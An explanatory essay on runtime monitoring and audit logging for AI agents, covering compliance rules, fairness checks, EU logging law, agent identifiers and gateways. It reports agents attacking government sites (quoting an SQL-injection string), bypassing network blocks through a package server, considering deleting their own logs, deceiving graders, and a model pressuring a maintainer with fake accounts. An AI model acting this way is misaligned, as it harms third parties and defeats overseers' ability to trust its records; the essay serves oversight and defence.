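*Runtime verification* is the study of checking rules against the events that a running system produces (its execution trace). The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describe a monitor that outputs true, false, or "?", which means that the events so far don't determine the answer. Once the monitor has output true or false, no later event can change the answer. How soon it can output one of these depends on the type of rule.

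A *safety* rule is one that a single bad event breaks for good. The office's approval rule is a safety rule, because one unapproved email breaks it. The monitor cannot output "true" for such a rule while the agent is running, because a later event may break it. An auditor can still confirm that the agent complied up to last Friday, which is often enough.

One event is enough to satisfy a *co-safety* rule, such as "a manager must review the agent's work at least once". A log entry for a review shows that the company has complied. But because the rule has no deadline, a log without a review never proves a breach.

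Promises that cover every case are harder to check. No finite log can settle whether a company follows the rule "whenever a customer asks for deletion, the company will eventually delete the data". A company that has ignored a request for three years could still comply tomorrow, and one that has met every request so far could ignore the next. Arfelt and colleagues had this problem with the GDPR's ban on keeping personal data longer than necessary, which they could write as a formula but not monitor. For requests to erase data, the regulation sets a limit of one month, so they wrote the rule with 30 days. If that time passes without a deletion entry, the verdict is "violate". The deadline makes the rule checkable, and the log must also record the date of the request, the date of the deletion, and an identifier showing that both concern the same data.

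Bollig's "?" is therefore different from "undecidable". Waiting may resolve a "?", because the deletion may happen next week, but it does not help a manager whose log has no draft numbers. Bollig calls a stretch of observations an "ugly" prefix if no continuation could lead to a definite answer.

Arfelt and colleagues tried their formulas on a real log from the Dreyer Foundation, which gives grants for developing the legal and architectural professions. The log held 12,151 events on 587 applications, but none was labelled "consent" or "legal ground". Someone who knew the foundation's work had to match entries to these terms. For instance, applicants could not submit the form without ticking a consent box, so each "application received" entry counted as consent.

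MonPoly found 17 violations. Eight applicants had withdrawn, and the foundation had never deleted their applications. Seven had supplied bank details before the foundation had approved a grant and so had any reason to hold them. One payment appeared in the log after the application was already marked complete. (The log predates the GDPR, so the foundation was under no obligation to comply with it at the time.)

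The last of the 17 was a payment on an application with no approval on record. The foundation may have paid without a decision, or the board may have approved the grant and nobody recorded the approval. MonPoly reports a violation in both cases, so a person has to find out which it was. Similarly, a log can show that an organisation claimed a legal ground, but not that the claim would hold up in court.

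### Rules that only many cases can settle

The rules so far apply to one event or a short sequence, but others depend on the combined effect of many events. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) observes that agents typically break compliance obligations through a combination of steps rather than any single step. The office agent might email a contractor a customer's postcode on Monday, date of birth on Tuesday and diagnosis on Wednesday. Together the three emails probably identify the customer, although none does so alone.

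Fairness between groups is the clearest example. Suppose an AI system decides on loan applications from two groups of 200 people each. It approves 100 applicants (50%) in one group and 70 (35%) in the other. Each of the 230 refusals may come with a plausible reason, so an auditor could read them one at a time without noticing anything wrong.

To find the disparity, the auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Without that field, the log shows 170 approvals out of 400, just as it would if the system had approved 85 people from each group. By Huang's argument, no checker can use that log to tell the two situations apart.

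Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool that runs such comparisons on a live stream of decisions. One of them is *demographic parity*:

|P(A = 1 | G = 1) − P(A = 1 | G = 0)| ≤ ε

Here A = 1 means approval, G is the group, and ε is the largest gap the rule allows. The gap in the loan example is 0.15, so the system passes if ε is 0.20 and fails if ε is 0.10. Somebody has to decide how much inequality is acceptable, so the right value of ε cannot be found in any record.

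The number of cases also matters. If both groups had the same chance of approval, a gap of 15 points or more would arise by luck only about three times in a thousand. With 20 people in each group, of whom 10 and 7 got loans, a gap that large would arise about four times in ten. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025), a simple running average gives the exact approval rate for past decisions, but no amount of data lets a monitor establish the long-run rate without assumptions about how the system may change. This is because a system can behave one way for any length of time and then switch.

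A real gap may still have an explanation other than unequal treatment, and checking for one requires more fields in the log. Suppose the system approves 60% of small loans and 20% of large ones, regardless of group. If 150 people in one group ask for small loans and 50 for large ones, it approves 90 + 10 = 100. If 75 people in the other group ask for small loans and 125 for large ones, it approves 45 + 25 = 70. These are the same totals as before, but people who ask for the same size of loan have the same chance of approval. If the log records the group but not the loan size, a reader can't distinguish this from unequal treatment. A reader also can't tell from the log whether loan size is a fair reason for the difference.

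Some definitions of fairness require facts that become available late or never. *Equalized odds* compares how often a system is right and wrong about each group, so it requires the true outcome. For COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders in the United States will reoffend, Baumeister and colleagues look at what happened in the two years after the assessment. When a lender refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

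These rules also affect how much data a company has to keep. A monitor that checks each run separately can usually discard it afterwards, but *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor for rules that relate several runs must store earlier runs. Running totals are enough for the simple approval gap, but an auditor who later wants to split the figures by loan size needs the individual cases, unless the company kept separate totals for each loan size from the start.

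Even outsiders can do the check if the records include the relevant field. EU law requires large online platforms to file a reason for every moderation decision in a public database, and the entries include the language of the content. Baumeister and colleagues used the database to examine the Google Play Store in December 2025. Automated systems consistently made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content. For German, the share often fell below 80%, except at weekends, when it came close to 100%. A regulator could use this difference to decide where to look, though it doesn't show that anyone got worse decisions.

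Ethnicity, religion and health are harder to record than language because the GDPR gives data about them special protection. The medical agent in the tests by Kahani and colleagues, for example, needs a patient's explicit consent before it handles health data. The principle of data minimisation, which is to collect only what a purpose requires, also discourages companies from asking for such data. A lender may be unable to show that it treats ethnic groups equally because it never asked anyone about ethnicity. Asking applicants to volunteer the information helps only partly, since those who answer may differ from those who don't. Baumeister and colleagues hope to add privacy protections to their tool that would allow comparing groups with less exposure of individuals.

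### Fairness, respect and honesty as recorded evidence

Ethical requirements rarely specify which facts to record. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises a procedure that social scientists who study measurement use for this problem. They first refine a broad idea into a precise concept, then choose indicators that someone can observe and count. Something is lost at both steps. In the loan example, "fairness" became "equal approval rates", which leaves out whether the system took an applicant's explanation into account or gave a reason that the applicant could contest. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding by Jacobs and Wallach that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than what they are said to measure.

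Respect loses more of its meaning when it is reduced to facts that a log can record. A company might decide that respecting customers means using the name they ask for, stopping messages when they ask, and not making them explain a bereavement twice. A log can record all of this, but an agent could follow every item and still reply to a widow in a breezy tone with an offer to upgrade the account. The company can test its indicators against other evidence of respect, such as complaints. If the indicators stay perfect while complaints about rudeness rise, the indicators are missing something.

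A program can check part of an agent's honesty by comparing its statements with the results of its tool calls. This would catch an agent that reported a booking when no reservation existed, but it would miss the fault in a case Huang describes. A telecoms agent in a benchmark read twice that a customer had data left, said so, and then sold the customer a top-up whose only justification was that the data had run out. The agent's statements were all true, but its decision was wrong, and a checker can find that fault only if the record connects each action with the facts that were supposed to justify it. Even with such a record, a checker would pass an agent that selects true facts in order to mislead.

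In Huang's data, the benchmark's own scoring flagged 231 of 456 runs, and adding three other methods raised the total to 407. Huang warns that the remaining 49 runs are not evidence of compliance, since all four methods may have missed the same thing.

A person therefore has to read the case when the verdict depends on what words mean. Take the rule "do not disclose information that could identify a customer". An email about "the baker on Mill Lane who had the kidney transplant" could identify the customer without giving a name, address or account number, so "none" would be a truthful entry in a field for personal identifiers. Nian and colleagues treat such rules as an open problem. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) offers a sensible way to divide the work for American health-privacy law. Its program leaves subjective concepts without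 a fixed meaning, checks as much of the rule as the log allows, and returns the part that needs more information. Arfelt and colleagues similarly have software confirm that each required message was sent, while human auditors read a sample to see whether the contents were adequate.

A random sample can miss rare problems. Suppose someone reads 24 of the office agent's 480 emails at random each day. If 1% of the emails are disrespectful, the reader has about a 21% chance of seeing one on a given day and about a 70% chance over five days, so it makes sense to read complaints and unusual cases as well.

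### The risk of box-ticking

Critics of data-protection practice complain of "tick-box compliance", and the complaint applies to everything above. Once a log has a field for approval, staff will make sure somebody fills it in. If an employee approves every draft within two seconds without reading any, the log still satisfies the formula. The formulas also don't measure how serious a breach is. In the Dreyer Foundation's log, a payment recorded late and an application that nobody ever deleted count equally as violations.

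This is a good reason not to rely on indicators alone, but they are still worth recording. A record can reveal careless approval. If the log shows when each draft appeared and when the employee approved it, an auditor will notice 480 approvals a day at two seconds each. Written indicators are also easier to dispute than an official's general impression. A customer who sees the company's list for "respect" can point out that it omits tone. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly argues that careful measurement exposes the assumptions behind an evaluation so that others can contest them.

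The critics are right that people adapt. Employees who learn that auditors look at timing will wait 20 seconds before clicking. Someone therefore has to keep reading some emails in full, including those whose fields show nothing suspicious. This is possible only if the harness saved the emails as well as the fields.

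## Choosing what to record

If a company chooses what to record only by working backwards from its rules, it may lack the information needed to investigate complaints that no rule anticipated, and it can't record that information afterwards. A sensible design therefore starts with a general list of what investigators tend to ask for, then adds whatever the company's own rules require.

### Which question each kind of information answers

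To find out what information the agent had, an investigator needs its inputs and everything it retrieved. If the office email disclosed something about the wrong customer, either the database returned the wrong file or the model mixed up two correct ones, and the investigator needs the retrieved text to tell which. Recording only that a query took place isn't enough, because repeating it later may return a different answer, for example if the customer has changed their address. The agent's outputs, including unsent drafts, show how it interpreted this information.

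Tool calls show what the agent tried to do, provided the record includes the arguments (the details passed to the tool) and the result. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the failed hack of a US Department of Education site that Transluce uncovered. On 17 June agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests, apparently to look up school statistics. A log of tool names alone would list every request as "fetch web page". But one request included the text `State_Id=1 OR 1=1`, a standard trick for getting a database to ignore its filters. Without the result, a reader can't tell whether an attack succeeded.

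Refusals, retries and fallbacks show how the agent behaved when it met an obstacle. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's attempt on 6 March to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The agent requested the data directly, then went through a service that converts web pages into text, and finally packed its own program into a web address. The early steps look ordinary alone, but the sequence shows the agent escalating. Refusals need their own entry because a model that declines a task calls no tool, so it leaves nothing in a log of tool calls. A fallback, such as a harness switching to a cheaper model when the usual one is busy, is as easy to miss.

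Entries for approvals and overrides show who allowed or stopped an action. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, asks for the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. For an override, the record must also include the agent's original proposal, because without it nobody can tell whether the human's correction was an improvement.

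Delegation between agents is harder to record. Suppose the office agent asks a second agent to summarise a customer's file, the second agent includes a diagnosis, and the office agent pastes the summary into an email. The second agent had permission to read the diagnosis, and the office agent never opened the medical file, so neither log alone shows a breach. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) calls this problem "decision diffusion" and concludes that no single log captures the complete decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every handoff, along with the intermediate outputs and relevant context.

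Recording the model version and settings helps a company find other cases with the same fault. If the leaks began with a model update on Tuesday, staff can search Tuesday's emails first. The settings include the agent's standing instructions and permissions, which someone can change quickly without telling anyone.

An investigator needs to know whom to ask and whom to stop, so the record identifies the user who gave the task, the agent that carried it out and the organisation operating the agent. Timestamps put the events in order, but clocks on different machines can disagree, so numbering the entries in sequence is a useful check.

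The controller ultimately cares about effects in the world, which usually appear in somebody else's records, such as the mail server's. These effects can also take a long time to appear. Chan gives the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for years. Bias may become visible only across many companies' decisions, so logs may have to be kept for longer than the agent that produced them.

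### What existing minimum sets contain

Large aircraft have had flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 parameters. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues drafted an open standard for an equivalent device in robots that interact with people (*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, 2022). The recorder receives data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision software but sends nothing back, so it can't affect the robot's behaviour.

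The idea dates from 2017, when Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder that would store the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the part of its software that handles ethical reasoning. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls this data crucial because it would let an investigator find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. In the 2022 draft, however, the robot's decision is an optional field, and the reason attached to it may be blank. The office agent has no ethical governor, and the nearest equivalent is its chain of thought, which is not always a reliable guide to why it acted.

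Every field about the robot's behaviour is optional in the draft. A robot could comply by storing little more than the time and a checksum (a number that reveals corrupted data). Some flexibility is reasonable, since a robot without a camera can't store pictures, but a rule to record whatever data the robot has would have allowed for that too.

The draft's worked example also shows why entries need to be numbered in order. A user's "Run" command has the same timestamp, to the millisecond, as a "Halt" command from about twelve seconds earlier. This is presumably a copying error, but an investigator who sorted the records by time would conclude that the user had stopped and started the robot at the same instant.

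The table compares this draft with three other sources of minimum requirements. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems and has a separate list for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The guidance for agents came out of an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 and isn't binding.

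| Minimum set | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box, 2022 draft | Robot's name and maker, a contact person, dates and times, checksums | Everything the robot did, unless the maker opts in; software version and operator are optional too |
| UN Regulation 157 | When the system switched on or off and why, requests for the driver to take over, driver overrides, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, severe failures, time, software version | What the sensors detected, why the system chose a manoeuvre, where the car was, who was driving |
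| Article 12, all high-risk systems | Events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after sale and in use | Any list of fields |
| Article 12, remote biometric identification | Start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, who verified the result | What the verifiers decided, input data for searches without a match, software version |
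| Singapore guidance for agents, 2026 | Inputs, tool calls with parameters, outputs, outcomes, reasoning including rejected plans | Formats and precision; its logging list also omits approvals, model version and time |

The biometric list is the most specific part of Article 12, but it requires only the names of the people who verified a match, not what they decided. It requires input data only for searches that found a match. If a camera system fails to match a wanted person, or misses people from one group more often than another, the minimum log won't show it. Recording the data needed to detect these misses would mean storing the face of everyone who walked past, so there is a good case for not requiring it.

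The Singapore guidance covers the most ground, but two companies could both follow it and produce logs that no auditor could compare.

The car recorder is probably the best model for an office agent, even though it leaves out so much. Nearly everything it records helps to show whether the person or the car was in control at a given moment. After a crash, this matters to the driver, the manufacturer and both their insurers, and a few short entries can establish it.

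### When the EU logging duty applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 12, which would have covered many high-risk systems from August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

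The logging duty in Article 12 applies to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without the required logs. The office agent, which drafts emails to customers, is probably not high-risk.

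The regulation attributes the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards, two of which concern logging. One is international, ISO/IEC 24970, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The comment period ended on 20 August, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

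Listings differ on whether ISO/IEC 24970 is finished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but marks the European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu lists the international text as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the European version's publication date, but that listing is from an earlier stage. If the date holds, companies will have less than six months after publication before the logging duty applies. Anyone who builds a log now will probably have to adjust it.

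### Handovers between people and AI systems

Article 12 says little about how people and AI systems pass work to each other, but *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* interprets it as covering these handovers in high-risk work. The paper proposes a schema that records each transfer of authority, the system's declared and observed roles, the points at which someone exercised oversight, and who owned the final decision. The schema also records "repair episodes", in which someone notices and corrects a misunderstanding, and "grounding signals", which are evidence that the person and the system were working from the same understanding.

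The comparison of roles may be the most useful of these. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top ten. The tool is officially there only to advise the recruiter, but nobody opens the other 190 applications, so the tool has decided those cases. An ordinary log would contain the ranking and the ten invitations, and nothing in it would look wrong.

The paper also applies its schema to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal in 2024 held the airline responsible for wrong information about fares that its chatbot had given a bereaved passenger. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but the airline disputed whether it was responsible for what the chatbot said. A log of inputs and outputs can't settle that question. But the tribunal settled it without any special log, so the case is better evidence that such disputes happen than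 that the schema is necessary to resolve them.

It is doubtful that Article 12 requires this information. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the article uses the word "traceability" once and the Act never defines it. The Act also treats a pipeline of several services and a model as a single AI system with one provider and one deployer, so it has no terms for handovers within that system. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) finds a firmer basis in Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. On this reading, a company can meet the literal terms of the logging duty and still have a record that is useless for oversight.

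The practical argument is stronger than the legal one, which may take years to resolve. Cars already record when control passes between person and machine, and an office agent hands work over far more often than a car.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a software team that took about 32 person-hours to set up Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing what language models do. The logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual person overseeing the AI system, so the team could not quite "trace exactly what happened", as one quoted reaction claimed. Identifying that person would have meant changing how people log in, and might have conflicted with their privacy. A company could reduce the conflict by recording reviewers under code numbers and keeping the list of names elsewhere. Staff may still be uncomfortable knowing that someone could look them up, but being identifiable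 is part of accountability.

### Agent identifiers

It can be just as hard to tell which agent acted. If a company runs five copies of the office agent through one mail account, the mail server's log shows the same sender for all five.

Chan proposed *agent identifiers* in January 2024. The company running an agent attaches an identifier to selected outputs, for instance as an extra line in each web request's header. The company must choose which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an AI agent was involved. The identifier can also lead to an *agent card*, which describes the underlying system, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. If several people report an agent for running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on the agent's transactions to find its card, then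 ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares an AI system's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which links one aircraft to its history of incidents and maintenance. The equivalent of the aircraft is an *instance*, meaning one user's history of interaction with a system, such as a single chat session. A system's name or a user account isn't enough to identify an instance, because an attacker can copy the name and two agents working for the same user can share the account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an internet address may not reliably identify an instance either. With an identifier for each instance, a controller could stop the one agent causing harm and leave the rest running.

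Some products already have part of this. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, cryptographically signs its web requests so that a website can verify where they came from.

Transluce's investigations show how much work it takes to attribute behaviour without such a signature. Cable and colleagues found attempts to hack three public data providers in the records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. They had to rely on shared targets, tactics and timing to tie two of the attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. They could not directly link the third attempt, against the University of New Mexico, to that group.

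In the Department of Education case, more than 10,000 requests included a tag beginning with "oai". Of these, 99.6% fitted a single question from a public benchmark, about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states. Together these clues are persuasive, although anyone could have added the tag. Transluce reported the attempted hack to the department on 25 September, 100 days after it happened.

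In late May and early June, Library and Archives Canada received 899 requests connected with divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them contained attacks. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI. The archive can therefore establish what happened, but it doesn't know who could explain it or prevent a repeat.

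Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page lists two volunteer reports from October 2026 as "Model and operator unknown". One concerns searches of historical newspapers across five archives. In the other, an agent analysed a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a test question, with its code split across 42 web addresses. Neither sounds dangerous, but if the agent in either report later did something harmful, nobody could connect the harm to the earlier activity.

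Other volunteers look for agents by their habits. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had an AI agent search the web for odd names that other agents gave themselves and phrases they reused (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). His group has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. This method works best on agents with conspicuous habits, and agents trained on each other's text could easily share those habits.

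Identifiers would have solved only part of this problem. The agents often sent their requests through urlquery.net or a Portuguese web archive, so the target website received them from the intermediary and would have received an identifier only if the intermediary passed it on. But the intermediary's log would have contained the identifier, which would have given investigators a place to start.

### Recording everything or recording selected events

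A company could record every detail of every run, or only the events it considers important. For text, storage seldom decides the choice. Suppose the office agent sends 480 emails a day on 250 days a year. Each email produces either ten log entries of 500 bytes or a full transcript of 200 kilobytes (very roughly 33,000 words, most of it retrieved files). For comparison, the last row takes the example in Winfield and colleagues' draft, in which a robot stores a 307,200-byte picture every ten seconds, and applies it to an eight-hour day.

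| What the company keeps | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Selected events | 2.4 MB | 0.6 GB |
| Full transcripts | 96 MB | 24 GB |
| A picture every ten seconds | 885 MB | 221 GB |

A year of full transcripts fits on a cheap memory stick, but if a thousand agents each saved a picture every ten seconds, the pictures would fill 221 terabytes a year.

Saving every model call in full can make a text log ten times as large. A language model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so the harness typically sends it the whole conversation again at every step. If a run has 20 steps and each adds 10 kilobytes, saving only the new text takes 200 kilobytes, while saving each call in full takes 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,100 kilobytes. If the harness shortens or drops earlier text to save space, the log also needs an entry for each cut, because the model may have acted without something it had read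 earlier.

Privacy is a better reason to record less. If each of those emails starts with a query that returns a customer's file, the transcripts will contain 120,000 copies of customer files after a year, and someone who breaks into the log could steal them without access to the database. Chan warns that when agents do much of what people used to do, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. A government or a company could use such records for surveillance.

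Some providers offer business customers access to models without logging, while still scanning the traffic for abuse as it happens. (Google's version, when Chan described it in 2024, kept logs for 72 hours.) This protects the customer's secrets, but if the scan misses a problem, nobody can go back and look for it.

The argument for recording everything is that people often learn only afterwards which events mattered. OpenAI, for example, did not discover June's unauthorised cryptocurrency payment until September, but it still had the model's chain of thought from the time. Chan suggests that logs could cover only actions above some level of significance. This works well for payments, because the amount is known when the payment happens, but badly for the office agent, whose blocked first email would have looked trivial until the customer complained.

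Limiting who can see the records removes some of the conflict. Chan distinguishes how much detail a person can see from how many records they can open. The office manager might see weekly totals, an auditor might see a sample with the names removed, and an investigator might open one customer's file after showing a compelling need. The CFTC, which regulates futures trading in the United States, similarly collects identifying information only on traders above a certain size. These limits reduce casual snooping, but the stored copies can still leak.

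For most agents that handle personal data, it seems best for the company to keep a short entry for every action and the full transcript of every run, but to delete most transcripts soon afterwards. It would keep transcripts longer for runs that involved a block, a retry, an override or a complaint, and for a random sample, say 24 of the 480 runs each day, to catch problems that those triggers miss. The robot recorder also keeps only recent history, because it overwrites the oldest record once its storage is full. With 16 gigabytes and the pictures in the table, it would hold about 18 days of records. That would be enough for the office customer, who complained the next day, but not for someone who discovers half a year later how their employer learned of an illness.

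## Recording from outside the system, and weighing its own account

Once a company knows what to record, it has to decide where to record it. When the office agent sends an email, the agent mentions it in its closing message, the harness adds it to the transcript, the mail server logs it, and the recipient has the email itself. If these accounts disagree, an investigator deciding which to believe needs to know what each source could record and whether the agent could have altered that record.

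### Where a recorder can sit

A *gateway* is a checkpoint that every tool call must pass before it runs. The *host* is the computer the agent runs on. Its operating system can keep a separate record of programs and files.

| Recorder | What it sees | What it misses | Can the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent (notes, closing message) | Plans and reasons, if the model writes them down | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong | Yes, all of it |
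| Harness | Text into and out of the model, tool calls, results, retries | What a tool did beyond the result it returned | Yes, if the agent can reach the harness's files or machine |
| Gateway | Every call sent through it, including blocked ones | Calls that take another route, and what an approved program does next | Not if it runs on a separate machine |
| Host | Programs started, files read and changed | The agent's reasons, and what the data means | Only with administrator rights |
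| Network | Destinations, times, amounts of data | The content of encrypted traffic, and who is behind a shared relay | Only by taking over the equipment that keeps the log |
| Outside party | What arrived, and what it did there | The sender's reasons, and attempts that never arrived | Only by breaking in |

Records in the agent's own workspace are the easiest to lose. METR found that during the July break-in at Hugging Face, some agents realised they could edit or delete logs stored in their own isolated environments. The agents concluded that a scorer would rely on a copy kept elsewhere, and METR thinks they were probably right. Without such a copy, a company would have had only logs that the agents could rewrite.

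The harness is the natural place to record a transcript because all of the model's text passes through it. But it can only record what a tool returns. If the mail tool returns "sent" and the server then rejects the message, the transcript will be wrong in the same way as the valve indicator at Three Mile Island was.

*ElephantBroker* (2026), a design for the software that agents run in, combines several observation points. A hook in the host platform intercepts each tool call before it runs. A proxy between the agent and the model scans prompts and replies, partly to catch tool requests that bypass the hook. Some applications can also run the same checks inside their own process, which saves a network trip. This option gives the least independence, since anyone who takes over the application also controls the recorder.

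According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the reason to watch the network is that most of the changes an agent can make ultimately require an outbound request. This is true of the office agent's emails and its queries to outside services, but a network log would not show it deleting a customer's file from a local disk. Relays are a bigger problem. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent reached it through the package server instead. A recorder at the edge of the network would have listed the package server as the source of the traffic.

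Even so, tools that monitored machines and networks raised all three of OpenAI's alerts between 27 June and 19 July. A model also set off a security alert during a UK AISI cyber test that someone had accidentally made impossible to solve. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

The party an agent acts on has the most independent record. OpenAI's responders found an account on an outside storage service where the agents had kept files, and Hugging Face's investigation had found the same account. Neither company had written the other's records, so the match was strong evidence. But an outside party may keep poor logs or have no reason to share them. Its records are also not entirely safe, since the agents had gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems. The recipient of the office email can't know about the blocked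 first draft, because it never left the company.

A recorder that the agent can't touch may still lose entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a log built outside the agent's reach and tested with several programs writing at once. With two writers, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.32%, without an error message or an attacker. Making each writer wait its turn stopped the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The test is worth repeating on any log that will be used with more than one agent.

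### One tool call through a gateway

Nian and colleagues report measurements from Aegis, a gateway for agents. Suppose the office agent's second draft goes through Aegis. The model requests the email tool and supplies a recipient, a subject and a body. Before anything runs, Aegis intercepts the request and extracts all its text, including text in nested fields. It then scans the text for signs of risk and checks the request against the company's policies.

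Aegis then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. This draft contains customer data and has no approval, so Aegis holds it and shows it to a reviewer on a dashboard. If the reviewer approves, the email tool runs. Aegis logs the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and decision in a form that reveals later changes. It also logs blocked and pending calls, so the first email would be on record.

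*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests further fields in a sample entry, which links each call to the session, the agent's current plan, the permission it used and the version of the policy that authorised it. The policy version matters if the company changes its rules between the email and the complaint.

The reviewer must also approve exactly what will run. Jing's first gateway checked only a description of the intended action, so an agent could get approval for one file and substitute another. In a test of seven variants of this trick, two deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied each approval to the file's exact contents, none of the seven ran.

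Nian and colleagues measured the delay over 1,000 consecutive calls. The median was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, a task with 20 tool calls would take about a sixth of a second longer, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Writing the log entry probably accounts for very little of the delay, since *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gateway in the core of the operating system, reports 0.73 microseconds per audit record. Waiting for a person's approval takes much longer, and took five minutes for the office's second draft.

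Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had assembled, which included hidden instructions, unauthorised tool use and data theft. It also wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, an office agent sending 480 harmless emails a day would have about six blocked.

These results show that a gateway can be fast, but they are much weaker evidence of how many attacks it would stop in practice. Aegis's developers were among its testers, and the testers chose the attacks. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with missing up to about 6% of such attacks (at 95% confidence), and real attackers look for whatever the rules don't cover. The harmless calls were routine database queries, file reads, requests to other services and text processing. An office's long and peculiar emails might cause more false alarms. The log identifies whatever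 made the call, but not the full chain of people and agents who asked for it.

Other tests gave less favourable results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes Agent-Sentry, which compares an agent's actions with a baseline from past runs. On two benchmarks, Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful attacks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through.

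Jing tried 117 commands that disguised a forbidden action, for example by reaching a protected file through an unusual path or another programming language. Without protection, 98.3% got through. With Jing's full gateway, 30.8% did, and adding an operating-system sandbox cut this to 7.7%. Jing counts a request for human approval as granted, on the cautious assumption that an unattended agent would approve its own requests. However, the combined system also refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks.

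Jing also ran some of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. One deleted a decoy file on another disk, reported success and left no sign that anything had gone wrong. A gateway's log of such a command could show only an approved, harmless-looking request. A host record of file changes would show the deletion, so a company needs both the log and the host record for any agent that can run its own programs.

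### What the agent says about itself

None of the outside recorders can show why an agent did something. A database log shows that the office agent opened the wrong customer's file, while its chain of thought might show that it had confused two people with the same surname. Models can be candid in this text, and OpenAI found that those in the July incident reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the automated graders.

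But the same model that wrote the email also wrote the agent's account of itself. The model may have left out what mattered, or given a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

Another problem with summaries is that someone has to read the original to check them. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

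A third summarised a case in which an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocuous description. The summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, wrote the summary. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a UK AISI hacking test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

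To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. They examined the model's actions and reasoning, and separately asked it what the test permitted. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

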